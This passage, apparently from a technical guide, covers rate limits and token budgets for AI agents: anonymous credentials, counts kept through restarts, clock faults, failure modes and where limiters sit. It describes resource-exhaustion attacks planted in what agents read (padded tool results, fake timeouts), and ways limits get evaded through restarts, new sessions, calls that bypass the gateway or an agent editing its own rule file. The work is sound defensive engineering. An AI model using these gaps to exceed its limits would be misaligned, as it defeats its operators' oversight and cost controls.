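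Microsoft researcher John Douceur described the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered a network of computers that have no information about each other except the messages they exchange. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can practically always pose as many. The exceptions require unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how closely they coordinate their checks.

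Tests of computing power don't remove the problem, because a participant with 100 times the minimum power can pass as about 100 participants. For example, the tool that Zeke promotes makes an agent solve a puzzle that takes 5 to 10 seconds of processor time, or pay a small fee, before each call. One processor can then make 6 to 12 calls a minute, which slows a runaway loop on a single machine, but someone with 100 processors can make 600 to 1,200.

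An operator that limits its own agents already has a central authority in its runtime. As long as only the runtime creates identities, Douceur's problem doesn't arise within the operator's system. A website visited by other people's agents doesn't control who creates their identities.

### Services that meet unknown agents

A service can ask outside agents to register. In *OpenPort Protocol*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that lets outside agents use a company's application. They call for rate limits by agent key and by network address, with quotas by tool and by tenant (a customer whose data the application keeps separate from other customers').

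The limit on each key still applies when an attacker uses one stolen key from 50 addresses, and the limit on each address applies when an attacker tries 50 stolen keys from one address. A customer with several valid keys gets an allowance for each, so a quota for the tenant has to limit the total. Zhu and colleagues also require the gateway to identify the tenant itself and never rely on an identifier that the caller supplies. They assume that keys will leak, so they apply the limits to requests with valid keys too and require that an administrator be able to cancel a key immediately.

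When agents aren't registered, a service can often count their calls only by network address. dbt Labs' *API rate limits* allows 5,000 requests a minute from each address, including requests through its MCP server, even though agents there log in. If a company sends all its agents' traffic through one address, the agents share that allowance, while one agent using ten addresses could make 50,000 requests a minute.

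A very low limit on each address can also stop an agent from calling any tools. nate describes an Amazon Web Services documentation server that allowed about one request per 15 seconds from each address. An agent has to send at least two opening messages before it can call a tool. The server refused the second, and the agent's software treated the server as down. Amazon fixed this in April 2026.

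IP addresses will probably become less useful for telling users apart as more agents run in data centres. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that many users' agents will share a small range of addresses and run on the same software and hardware, so a site will struggle to tell honest users from malicious ones. Blocking the source of an attack may block everyone on that AI platform.

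Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a site doesn't need to know who its visitors are if it can be sure that each one stays under a limit. The limit has to be tied to something scarce, or an attacker can create as many identities as it needs. Mozilla's examples include phone numbers, paid subscriptions and long-standing accounts. An attacker who wants a larger allowance then has to pay for more identities. If each identity costs $100 and allows 1,000 requests an hour, 10,000 requests an hour cost $1,000 to set up. That would stop most spam but not a wealthy attacker with a valuable target.

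### Anonymous credentials that carry a limit

The difficulty is to prove that a visitor has something scarce without revealing who the visitor is. Privacy Pass, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), does this with single-use digital tickets. (The standard calls them tokens, but they have nothing to do with a language model's tokens.) Cloudflare explains how an AI platform could use them:

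1. The user logs in to the platform, which allows each user a fixed number of tickets, such as 100 an hour.
2. The user's software generates a random number for each ticket and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen.
4. The agent hands over one number and its signature with each request. The site checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before.

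The site can then enforce the limit without learning which user sent a request, and the issuer cannot tell when it signed the ticket. The platform has a reason to enforce the limit of 100 an hour, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that let its users get too many tickets.

This has some drawbacks. Each request needs its own signature. An agent can't safely use the same ticket at two sites, because the sites could link the visits. Nobody can cancel issued tickets, so a site that detects an attack can refuse one request but has to accept the attacker's remaining tickets.

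Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the first two drawbacks. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, 2026) describes a design in which an agent obtains one credential and derives a fixed number of tickets from it for each site. The site stores a tag from each ticket. The tags don't reveal that two tickets came from the same credential, but an agent that exceeds its limit has to repeat a tag, and the site can then refuse the request. The issuer and the site must belong to the same operator, because checking a ticket requires the issuer's private key.

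A site can also make each credential valid only for the current time window. Like any fixed window, the limit can then let through up to 2*N* requests around a reset.

In Cloudflare's measurements, its server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tickets of the faster existing kind. But checking each ARC ticket took 0.74 milliseconds, compared with 0.057 for the existing kind. By these figures, ARC saves the server time only if the agent uses fewer than about 140 of its 1,000 requests.

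*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, of Google and Cloudflare, 2026) proposes Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) to make cancellation possible. The credential contains a hidden balance. With each request, the agent proves that the balance is high enough, and the server subtracts the credits used and returns an updated credential without learning the balance. If the server suspects an attack, it can subtract more, or return nothing and leave the agent without a credential.

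Because the agent needs the updated credential for its next request, it can make only one request at a time. Schlesinger counts this as an advantage in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, and it rules out a race between parallel calls on the same credential. However, an agent whose requests take two seconds each can make no more than 30 a minute, whatever its balance. Cloudflare suggests that an agent use an ARC credential once, on first contact with a site, and receive an ACT credential for its later requests there.

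None of this is a finished standard. According to the IETF's record of the ARC draft by Hernandez, Yun and Wood, the working group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version with "post-quantum unlinkability". With this property, even someone with a future quantum computer could not link a user's visits. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains that the existing tickets already have it. A quantum computer could forge new tickets but could not connect old ones to the people who received them. Replacing them with ARC would have given up some of that protection, since a site could have stored its visitors' tickets and linked them years later. The ACT draft was still an individual proposal in February 2026, and the working group is looking for alternatives with post-quantum unlinkability.

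Cloudflare announced in June 2026 that it would develop Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. In the design Mozilla describes, an organisation that knows the user, such as a subscription service, issues an endorsement. The user's browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential similar to ACT, with an adjustable balance. The credential works at one site or at a group of sites that share a limit. The site learns only whether the visitor is under the limit.

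Mozilla suggests that an agent could carry its user's credentials or that the company running the agent could endorse it. If a person's agents all draw on the same credential, one busy agent uses up the others' allowance, as with the parallel runs at Sentry. The site can't tell the agents apart because the design prevents it from linking their requests, so the user's own software would have to divide the allowance.

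rud.is' *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that attackers will farm endorsements, and that the likely remedy, tying them to approved hardware, would bring back the control by large companies that PACT is meant to avoid. The post also warns that archive crawlers, feed readers, security researchers and Tor users may have nobody to endorse them. Mozilla's answer is that visitors without an endorsement could still use today's methods, such as solving a puzzle or creating an account. Whether that remains a real option depends on how many sites keep offering it once most visitors have credentials.

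### Privacy against attribution

A rate limit bounds what each credential can do, but after an incident a service often needs to know who was responsible. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early draft that has had little security review, describes a scheme that gives each automated agent an anonymous credential from a body that has checked its owner. A site can then limit each agent separately, but Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the site can't use the credential to keep a list of banned agents or to audit what a particular agent did.

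Anonymity also weakens the limit. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an agent can obtain several credentials if registration takes little money or effort. Two agents can also pool their allowances when they visit different sites. If Bob's agent never visits a shop, Alice's agent can use Bob's allowance there and make twice as many requests as the shop intended. Their design uses ARC, which the IETF has stopped working on, so the design needs a replacement for ARC, although they note that other implementations are possible.

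An anonymous limit seems reasonable for reading public pages, because almost all the harm comes from volume, and a site that knows each visitor is under the limit gains little from knowing their names. A service should require a verified login for payments and account changes, even from an agent with a valid anonymous credential, because a single call can do serious damage and someone may have to reverse it or take responsibility for it.

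An operator has no similar reason to hide its agents' identities from itself. It can let them present anonymous credentials to outside sites while its own gateway records which agent used which credential, and when. If a site complains about a burst of requests at 12:03, the operator can find the agent that sent them and stop it without blocking the others.

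## Keeping the count through crashes and restarts

A count kept only in memory goes back to zero at every restart. If the limit is *N* calls per window, *k* restarts within one window allow up to (*k* + 1) × *N* calls. For example, an agent limited to 20 emails an hour can send up to 260 in an hour if its process restarts every five minutes, because 12 restarts divide the hour among 13 runs.

Ordinary faults are enough to cause this. Programs crash, machines run out of memory, and companies replace running software with new versions, sometimes several times a day. Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts crashed ones within seconds. If an agent repeatedly sends one email, crashes while reading the mail server's reply and restarts ten seconds later, it sends about 360 emails an hour. Its count never rises above 1, so the limiter never refuses a call and no alert on refusals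 goes off.

*Pattern #26 — Counter Not Persisted Across Restart*, a guide to one bug in agent software, describes a data team whose contract allowed 10,000 requests a day to a supplier. The team kept the count in memory, so each restart erased it, and began releasing new versions every Tuesday at 2 pm. On eight Tuesdays in a row, the program made between 12,000 and 16,000 requests, and the supplier charged for the excess. Engineers spent two weeks checking the comparison with the limit, which was correct, before one of them compared the restart times with the daily totals.

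The story is anonymous, so outsiders can't check it, and one detail doesn't fit. The count supposedly reached 10,000 both before and after the restart, which would make 20,000 in total. But the story explains convincingly why the team's tests missed the bug. Every test started from zero, and none restarted the program in the middle of a day. A better test uses 6,000 of the 10,000 requests, discards the counter, creates a new one and checks that it allows only 4,000 more.

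*How to Implement MCP Server Rate Limiting*, a vendor's guide, says that losing the count on restart is acceptable on a single server because the count is temporary anyway. That is reasonable when windows are short and restarts are rare. With a limit of 10 calls a minute and one restart a week, the reset allows at most 10 extra calls a week. But with a limit of 240 calls a day, a single restart can allow another 240.

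### What to save, and when

The limiter has to save the data its counting method uses: a count and start time, a list of timestamps, or a bucket's level and last refill time. It should save this data under an ID that the agent keeps across restarts, because process numbers and session IDs change. It can delete a timestamp once it is older than the window, and a bucket's record once the bucket has had time to refill completely.

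Other safeguards also have state that needs saving. The documentation for kova, a software kit that gives agents a wallet, lists spending counters, rate-limit windows, circuit-breaker state and records for recognising repeated requests. According to the documentation, a restart without a persistent store could let an agent exceed its spending limits.

The limiter can save each call before or after the call runs, and a crash has opposite effects in the two cases. Suppose the saved count is 19 and the limiter records each email after sending it:

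1. The limiter reads 19 and allows an email.
2. The email leaves.
3. The process crashes before the limiter saves the new count.
4. After the restart, the limiter reads 19 again and allows another email.

The agent has now sent 21. If the limiter had saved 20 before sending, a crash before the email left would have used up one email of the agent's allowance, but the limit would have held. When up to *m* calls run at once, a crash can waste up to *m* permits if the limiter updates the count before each call, or leave up to *m* calls uncounted if it updates the count afterwards. Repeated crashes can leave any number of calls uncounted. If the agent crashed after every email, before the limiter saved the new count, the saved count would still be zero after 360 emails.

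Recording first works only if the limiter waits for the store to confirm the write. The store must confirm only after the data is on the disk, because a power failure can wipe out data that the operating system has accepted but not yet put there. This usually takes milliseconds, a small delay for an agent that waits seconds for its model.

AgentGuard, a proxy that checks agents' calls, saves less often. It makes its decisions from token buckets in memory, copies them to SQLite (a single-file database) in the background, and reloads them when it starts, so that a restart doesn't refill every bucket. A crash loses only the count of calls made since the last copy, but those calls can include a whole burst. If the software copied its buckets every five seconds and a loop used up a 40-token bucket in one second, restarting after a crash before the next copy would restore all 40 tokens.

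After a restart, the limiter may find recorded calls whose outcome it doesn't know. It should count them, just as it counts an email whose confirmation never arrived. It should not resend them automatically, because a customer could then receive the same email after every crash. *Agent libOS* follows this rule. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a call ran, the system may request a receipt from the outside service, where the developer has provided a way to do so, but it never repeats the call blindly.

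### Clocks that restart or move backwards

A monotonic clock is the right choice within one run, but on most systems it resets when the machine reboots, so readings from before the reboot can't be compared with later ones. The limiter therefore has to save ordinary dates and times, which come from a clock that other software can change.

The effect of a clock moving backwards depends on the code. The sliding log in Microsoft's *agentmesh-mcp 3.2.1* treats a timestamp in the future as zero seconds old and keeps it. Suppose an agent sends ten emails at noon under a limit of ten a minute, and the clock then moves back an hour. The limiter refuses everything until the clock reads 12:01, 61 minutes later. This is safe but confusing, because every refusal in the first hour gives a waiting time of 60 seconds.

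The repaired counter in *Pattern #26* can let an agent exceed its daily limit. It resets to zero whenever the saved date differs from today's, so if the clock moves back past midnight, the count resets then and again when the clock next reaches midnight. Resetting only when today's date is later than the saved one would prevent this.

To guard against the clock being set back, the limiter can save the latest time it has read and never let its own clock fall below that. A jump forward is harder to catch, because after a restart it looks the same as a long shutdown. The limiter can take the time from a trusted server, or it can count only its own running time. With a one-hour window, if a recorded email is 20 minutes old when the machine shuts down for the night, a limiter that counts only running time still treats it as 20 minutes old the next morning and keeps it in the count for another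 40 minutes. This limiter also has to save the ages regularly. Otherwise, an agent that restarts every five minutes would never get its hourly allowance back.

Phones and computers use similar rules to stop someone from clearing a count of wrong passcodes by restarting the device. On an iPhone, the Secure Enclave (a separate security processor) enforces the delays after wrong passcodes. According to Apple, a restart during a delay leaves the delay in force and starts its timer again, so restarting 50 minutes into a one-hour delay means waiting another full hour. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects keys and counts failed attempts to use them. Microsoft's *How the TPM mitigates dictionary attacks* describes a chip under Windows 8 that allows 32 failures and clears the count after 64 hours without another failure. Windows 8 certification doesn't require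 the chip to clear failures while the computer is off. Dell's *TPM Failure Tries, Recovery Time and Lockout Recovery* gives a period of 24 hours and says that the timer resets when the chip powers up, so the chip has to stay powered for the whole lockout.

### Full buckets and old backups

A token bucket usually starts full, which is fine for a new agent. But if the limiter creates a full bucket every time it starts, each restart gives the agent another *b* calls. With a capacity of 20 and a restart every five minutes, that adds up to 240 calls an hour, not counting refills.

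A bucket that starts empty keeps its bound of *b* + *rt* calls in time *t* even if the limiter saves no state, because restarting it can only discard permits. A limiter that uses a sliding log can keep its bound by refusing all calls for one full window after starting, so that no window contains calls from two runs. The operator has to make sure the old process has stopped before the wait begins, since companies often run the old and new versions side by side during an update.

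These are useful fallbacks for short windows, but with long ones they can stop the agent altogether. A bucket that refills at 10 permits an hour needs six minutes to gain its first permit, so an agent that restarts every five minutes would never send anything.

Restoring a backup returns the count to its value at the time of the backup. Suppose the agent sends 20 emails between noon and 12:30, and an administrator then restores a backup from 11:55. The limiter finds no record of those emails and allows up to 20 more. This is worse for a budget because the error doesn't go away with time. Restoring a backup from Monday gives back everything the agent has spent since then.

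An agent's own saved state is a poor place to keep the count, because resuming the agent from an earlier state also restores the earlier count. *Pattern #26* recommends keeping quota counters in a LangGraph agent's saved state, which survives a crash but has this problem. *Agent libOS* instead checks old state against current records. When someone starts a copy of an agent from a saved state, the system drops any permission that has since expired or been revoked, and any that allowed only a set number of uses.

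If the limiter's store is restored from a backup, the limiter needs a way to detect missing entries. It can number its entries and keep the latest number in a second place. If the restored store ends at entry 4,100 and the second place holds 4,350, then 250 calls are missing. The operator can recover them from the mail server's log of sent messages or the provider's bill. For a rate limit, the operator can also keep the agent waiting until a full window has passed.

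### When the store is lost

A limiter that can't read or update its count can fail closed, which means refusing all calls, or fail open, which means allowing them.

Failing closed stops useful work. If the store is down for half an hour, the email agent's customers wait half an hour longer for an answer. If the agent runs something that must not stop, such as the response to a network fault, the delay can do more harm than letting the calls through.

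Failing open removes the limit for as long as the outage lasts. At the accounting agent's pace of 250 calls a minute, an agent would make 2,500 calls during a ten-minute outage. A runaway agent can also cause the outage itself, if its loop floods the limiter with enough requests to bring down the store.

For emails, payments and changes to data, failing closed seems clearly better, since the limit is there to contain an agent that has gone wrong. Reads that use few resources can often fail open. An operator that can't block these actions entirely can keep a small emergency allowance in memory, such as two emails an hour. The worst case is then two emails an hour for each machine, plus two more for each restart, which the operator can plan for.

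The limiter also has to tell an agent with no record from one whose record it couldn't read. A new agent should get a fresh count. But if a container (a packaged copy of a program) starts without its disk attached, the limiter finds an empty folder, and every agent looks new. The runtime tracks which agents it has started before, so if one of them has no record, the limiter can treat the store as lost.

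The repaired counter in *Pattern #26* fails open on storage errors. If its file is damaged, it logs a warning, starts from zero and overwrites the damaged file with that zero, destroying any data that could have been recovered. If it can't save, it keeps counting in memory. Both choices suit a data pipeline better than an agent that can send payments.

### What published limiters save

Four published limiters for agents or model calls differ considerably in what they keep. go-ratelimit's *Architecture* documents a library that limits calls to model providers. agent-envoy is a server that passes messages between coding agents. The third limiter is Microsoft's sliding log, discussed above. PolicyLayer's *How to Rate Limit MCP Tool Calls (With YAML Policy Examples)* describes the fourth, a commercial gateway for which the company's own account is the only evidence.

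| Limiter | When it counts a call | What survives a restart | If it can't read the saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-ratelimit | After the call | Whatever the program last saved to a text file or SQLite | Starts empty if the file is missing, returns an error if it is damaged |
| agent-envoy | Before the call | Only the buckets it had moved out of memory | Creates a new, full bucket |
| Microsoft | Before the call | Nothing, unless the developer adds a store | Depends on the added store |
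| PolicyLayer | Before the call, with a refund if the call fails | The counters, in SQLite by default | Not described |

go-ratelimit can lose calls at two points. The program first asks whether it may send, then makes the call, then records the usage in memory, and finally saves the record in a separate step. A crash before either of the last two steps leaves the call out of the saved count. The documentation recommends SQLite when several processes share the limiter, but each save deletes the stored usage and writes the saving process's own record in its place. If one process has made 30 requests, another has made 20 and the second saves last, the database holds only 20. Adding each call to the database as a separate entry, before sending it, would fix both problems.

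The limiter in agent-envoy saves a bucket to the database only when its memory is full and it has to make room for another agent, although the code comments describe an in-memory cache that writes its changes through to the database. With too few agents to fill the memory, it saves no buckets. If the database returns an error, the limiter gives the agent a full bucket. It also saves bans to the database but doesn't load them when it starts, so a restart lifts every ban.

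A restart has little effect on the rate at the default settings. A bucket holds 100,000 permits and gains 50,000 a second, so a restart gives back at most two seconds' worth. The refill rate must be a whole number of permits per second, so the slowest possible refill is 3,600 an hour. These settings suit a message server, but they can't express a limit of 20 emails an hour. The lifting of bans after a restart is the more serious fault.

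Microsoft's code correctly checks the count and records the call before the call runs. A single function does both, and a developer who adds a database has to write that same combined function, so the two steps are harder to separate by mistake. The code also uses ordinary clock time, so its timestamps would still be usable after a restart. But the only store in the limiter's code is in memory, so a restart clears the count. The example in Agent Governance Toolkit's *AgentMesh MCP Rust crate*, the documentation of version 4.0.0, uses that store with a limit of 10 calls a minute, so each restart allows at most 10 extra calls. If a developer copied the example and changed the window to a day, the limit would be much weaker than the one they had set.

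PolicyLayer says that its counters survive restarts, so an agent that has spent $8,000 of a $10,000 daily cap still has only $2,000 left after an update. The gateway reserves the amount, forwards the call, and cancels the reservation if the call fails. The company presents this as an advantage because a failed payment doesn't use up the allowance. However, a failed call may still have had an effect. If GitHub creates an issue but the reply gets lost, canceling the reservation lets the agent create another. The gateway should cancel a reservation only when the outside service confirms that the call had no effect. PolicyLayer doesn't describe what happens if the gateway crashes after making a reservation but before learning the outcome. Leaving the reservation in place would be the safe choice.

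### A budget that restarts cannot renew

*Bounded Autonomy* goes further than these limiters. It proposes a model token budget that an agent can't renew by restarting, changing its name or trying again.

The paper assumes an attacker who wants to run up the bill and controls what the agent reads, such as documents, database records, tool results and error messages. The attacker can't alter the Host, the operator's software that runs the task and keeps the accounts. The attacker also can't bypass the Gateway, the part of the Host that all model and tool calls pass through. An attack can succeed even if the agent finishes its task, because the operator still pays for the waste.

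Before the task begins, the Host divides it into a fixed set of subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. To decide whether a subtask is finished, the Host ignores the agent's claim and checks the application's own records, for example to see whether an order now appears as cancelled. It opens the subtasks that depend on it only after the records confirm that it is finished.

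Each subtask receives one grant of tokens when it opens. The Host saves the grant permanently under the subtask's identity. The subtask therefore gets no second grant if the agent restarts or receives a new identity, or if the subtask is renamed or replanned.

The size of the grant comes from earlier tasks without an attack. For each completed subtask, the Host calculates the most credit it needed at any moment, including the full reservation for the next call. Suppose the first two calls used 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, and the third used 14,000 after reserving 30,000. The subtask used 36,000 tokens but needed 52,000 in credit. The Host takes the highest such figure from each training task, finds the 95th percentile, and corrects it using tasks that it had held back. The result is the reference demand *Y*. With *q* as the reservation for the subtask's first call,

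grant = 1.02 × the larger of *Y* and *q*

If the grant doesn't fit within the remaining budget, the Host refuses it instead of issuing a smaller one.

The correction treats an unfinished training task as infinitely demanding, and the method gives no result if too many tasks are unfinished. With the 58 banking tasks used for training, it allows only one unfinished task. Yet the undefended agent completed just 45% of the banking test tasks with either of the two models tested. Perhaps the researchers used only completed runs for training, but the paper doesn't say, and an operator who wanted to copy the method would need to know.

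### The four-stage call and the recovery pool

Every call then goes through four stages, and the Gateway saves its progress as it goes:

1. **Reservation.** The Gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use and saves the reservation together with the intended call.
2. **Dispatch.** It saves the fact that it is sending the call, then sends it. If the outcome remains unknown, the reservation stays in place and the Gateway doesn't blindly send the call again.
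3. **Settlement.** It charges the tokens actually used, whether or not the call succeeded, and returns the rest to the account they came from.
4. **Verification and release.** It checks the result and any side effects before passing the result to the agent. It can withhold a result that the operator has already paid for.

Because the reservation comes first, a crash at any stage leaves a record of at least as many tokens as the call could have used. The total also has to balance at all times. If *H* is the cap on the whole task,

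*H* = tokens used + tokens reserved + unspent grants + unallocated tokens + recovery pool

The recovery pool lets the agent continue after an interruption without receiving a second grant. In the experiments, it was 10% of *H*, and all subtasks shared it. The Host allows at most three recovery attempts per task, one at a time, and failed attempts count toward the limit. An attempt can follow an exhausted grant, a detected loop or a temporary fault such as a timeout. Before each attempt, the Host has to settle how much the interrupted calls used and establish what they did. It doesn't repeat an operation if it can't tell whether that operation ran.

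A task might have a cap of 500,000 tokens, with 450,000 for grants and 50,000 for recovery. Suppose a subtask with a grant of 80,000 stops after using 60,000. The agent can resume it only with tokens from the recovery pool, and the unused 20,000 go back to the general account for other subtasks. If the first recovery uses 30,000 tokens, the task's other two recovery attempts must share the remaining 20,000. The task can't use more than 500,000 tokens, however often the agent restarts.

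In *Bounded Autonomy*, an agent that keeps failing gets closer to a final stop each time, whereas RATION's thresholds rise by half after each interruption and have no maximum.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested the system on 127 simulated tasks from τ²-bench, where agents use tools to serve customers of an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, plus three simple practice tasks. They used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline was the same agent with the same subtasks but without the grants, the Gateway's accounting or the recovery pool.

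Without an attack, the defence did not lower task completion and barely changed average token use. With Qwen, the defended agent and the baseline both completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek, the defended agent completed 86% of tasks and the baseline 83%, and the defended agent used 1.4% fewer tokens. Token use varied more by type of task. With Qwen, the defended agent used 9.1% more tokens on telephone tasks and 20% fewer on banking tasks.

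The researchers then simulated three attacks, each at four strengths. One added long, useless messages to the conversation, which the model rereads at every turn. Another padded a tool's result with repeated text. The third made tool calls return false timeout errors with a request to try again. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, defended | Tasks completed, baseline → defended |
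|---|---|---|---|
| Four added messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The defence clearly worked against oversized results. Its token use stayed between about 201,000 and 219,000 at every strength, while the baseline's rose from 285,500 to 912,800. With DeepSeek, it used about 186,000 tokens instead of 720,000. But the Gateway also limits the size of tool results, and the researchers didn't test that limit by itself. A simple cap on result length might have achieved much of the same reduction.

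A firm budget can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. With the added messages, the defended agent used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed 14 percentage points fewer tasks, a gap that chance alone probably doesn't explain with 127 tasks. The five-point gain under false timeouts could easily be due to chance. With DeepSeek, the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the baseline at the highest strength of all three attacks.

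The timeout test is weak evidence about runaway loops. It used at most four errors per task, and even the baseline's token use rose by only about a fifth compared with no attack. The accounting agent's loop made more than 15,000 calls. The experiment didn't include a case like that, but a budget should help far more there, because the baseline would keep using tokens while the defended agent stopped at its cap.

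Recovery was essential. Averaged over all four strengths, the defended agent with Qwen completed 58% of tasks under the added messages, but only 21% with recovery switched off. The figures were 64% and 23% for padded results, and 55% and 31% for false timeouts. Recovery used between 19% and 39% of the pool. One-time grants evidently interrupt a lot of work that the agent could still finish, so an operator who copied the grants without the pool would probably find the system too strict.

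None of these tests restarted the Host, damaged its records or restored an old copy of them, so only the design supports the claim that restarts can't renew a grant. The tests also didn't cover the hardest case after a crash, where a call runs but the agent never receives its result. The simulation produced false timeouts by blocking each call before it reached the tool.

The paper's guarantee also excludes attackers who take over the Host, calls that bypass the Gateway, side effects that the Host can't observe and token-metering faults. If a provider reports more tokens than the Gateway reserved, the Gateway ends the task, but the cap may already have been exceeded. The operator also needs tasks that can be divided in advance and an application whose records show whether each subtask is finished. These requirements suit refunds and flight changes much better than open-ended research.

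The cap also applies to a single run of a task. If a scheduler restarts a crashed task as a new run, the agent gets a new set of grants, a full recovery pool and three more attempts. To prevent this, the scheduler has to resume the old run under its old identity or count the new run against a longer-term budget for the agent.

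## Where the limiter sits and what happens at the limit

A limiter that counts emails accurately still fails if the agent can send email without going through it. Where the operator puts the limiter determines which calls it counts and whether the agent can interfere with it. The operator also has to decide what happens to the first email over the limit, because a refusal can start a new loop or leave a task half finished.

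### Four places for a limit

| Place | What it can count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Whatever the model keeps track of | The model may miscount or ignore it |
| Library in the agent's process | Calls made through the library | Other code in the process may go around it or change it |
| Gateway outside the process | Calls from any agent that go through the gateway | It misses calls that take another route |
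| The service called | Every request that reaches the service | It knows nothing about other services, and often can't tell one agent from another |

Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement, which depends on the agent's cooperation, from hard enforcement, in which software outside the agent stops it whether or not it cooperates. A limit in the prompt is soft. They cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets stated in the prompt.

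A soft limit is still useful alongside a hard one, because an agent told that it has four emails left can write to the four most urgent customers. Without that information, it may email the first four names in the list.

One of Ye and Tan's experiments suggests that tight limits, combined with telling agents how much they have used, can greatly reduce token use. Agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems under tight limits and again under much looser ones. The tight limits allowed 50,000 tokens, three rounds of revision and six model calls, and the agents' prompts told them how much they had used. The looser limits allowed up to six rounds and any number of tokens. Average use was 3,461 tokens under the tight limits and 34,606 under the looser ones. Agents solved 37 problems under the tight limits and 42 under the looser ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

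The token cap probably did little, since few of the limited runs can have come near 50,000 tokens. The saving must have come mostly from the prompts and the caps on rounds and model calls, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

A library in the agent's process enforces a hard limit on ordinary tool calls, because it checks the count whatever call the model generates. It is also the easiest option to add. In Ye and Tan's comparison of eight agent frameworks, four have built-in rate limiting and the other four partial support. But if the agent can run its own code in that process, the code may be able to change the count, so the operator should run such code in a separate process that has no access to the limiter.

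A gateway keeps the count where the agent can't change it, and can apply one limit to agents built with different frameworks. The last place to stop a call is the service that receives it. A cap on the mail account applies to every email sent with that account's password, whichever program sent it. However, the operator may not be able to set that cap, and it won't apply to emails sent through a second provider.

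Using both also lets the operator detect calls that bypassed the gateway. If the gateway recorded 18 emails in an hour and the mail provider recorded 23, five went out by another route, which the operator can then find and close.

### The requirements for a reference monitor

A limiter must meet the same three requirements that James Anderson set out for a reference monitor in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks programs' attempts to use data or devices. It must check every attempt, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

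For an email limit, the first requirement covers everything that causes an email to go out. This may include a mail tool, a customer-records tool, a shell command and a calendar tool whose invitations arrive as emails. The operator can meet the requirement in three steps:

- Give the mail password only to the gateway, so that a shell command can't use it.
- Block connections from the agent's machine to mail servers.
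- Label each tool with its effects, such as "sends a message to someone outside the company", and count by effect instead of by tool name. The gateway should refuse a new tool until someone has labelled it.

Under the second requirement, the agent must be unable to change the limiter's code, the stored count, the settings, the clock or the identity under which the limiter counts its calls. A settings file is easy to forget. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that checks the tool calls of agents on a developer's own computer. Its rules are in a file in the user's home folder, and changes take effect immediately, so an agent with write access to that file could raise its own limit. The operator should keep the file under an account that the agent can't use.

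The third requirement favours simple limits. A developer can read a counter of a few lines in a minute and test it thoroughly. Rules that interpret the content of a call are harder to get right, even when they are short. In Aravind's tests, AgentWall's rule against deleting everything on the computer also blocked the deletion of one temporary folder, because the two commands begin with the same characters. AgentWall should have asked the user instead. This mistake was harmless, but a rule that matches too little would let through calls it should block.

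### Two kinds of limit in Amazon's AgentCore

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that limits belong at the gateway because every call passes through it. Whether every call does so depends on how the customer sets up the agent. Elsewhere, AWS states more precisely that enforcement applies to tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

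The gateway's rate limits can cap a user's requests, model tokens and open connections. AWS's reason for counting all three is that a retry loop makes many requests, a task that needs a lot of reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open while sending very little.

AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains how to combine limits. A customer groups calls by up to ten properties, such as the user's verified identity and the tool, and sets a rate for each group. A gateway can have up to 50 of these limits, and a call must pass all of them.

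These limits use windows of one second or one minute. If rates are whole numbers, as the documented range suggests, the lowest limit above zero is one call a minute. That allows 60 calls an hour and 1,440 a day, so a customer can't use it to hold an agent to 20 emails an hour. The limits also fail open by default, including when the gateway can't determine a property it needs to group the call. AWS warns customers not to rely on them alone for security.

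For longer windows, AgentCore has rules written in Dogwood, a language AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language whose rules apply to one request at a time. Dogwood rules can also refer to the agent's earlier actions. The example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* counts the transfers requested in the last five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the current transfer if the count is more than three, so the gateway refuses the fourth.

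A window can last up to 24 hours, but the count covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session ID. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, so the rule is "not a security control against a determined caller." The operator's own software should assign the session ID, as it should any counter key.

Even then, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or changing one of these rules ends all active sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history. An agent that has used up its 20 emails can send 20 more whenever someone edits the rules. To prevent this, an operator should stop the agents before an edit and wait a full window before restarting them.

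A missing session ID is less of a problem, because AgentCore rejects any request without one if the rules depend on history. By default, though, the same gateway allows a call when it can't determine whose rate limit applies.

### Short rules that don't do what they should

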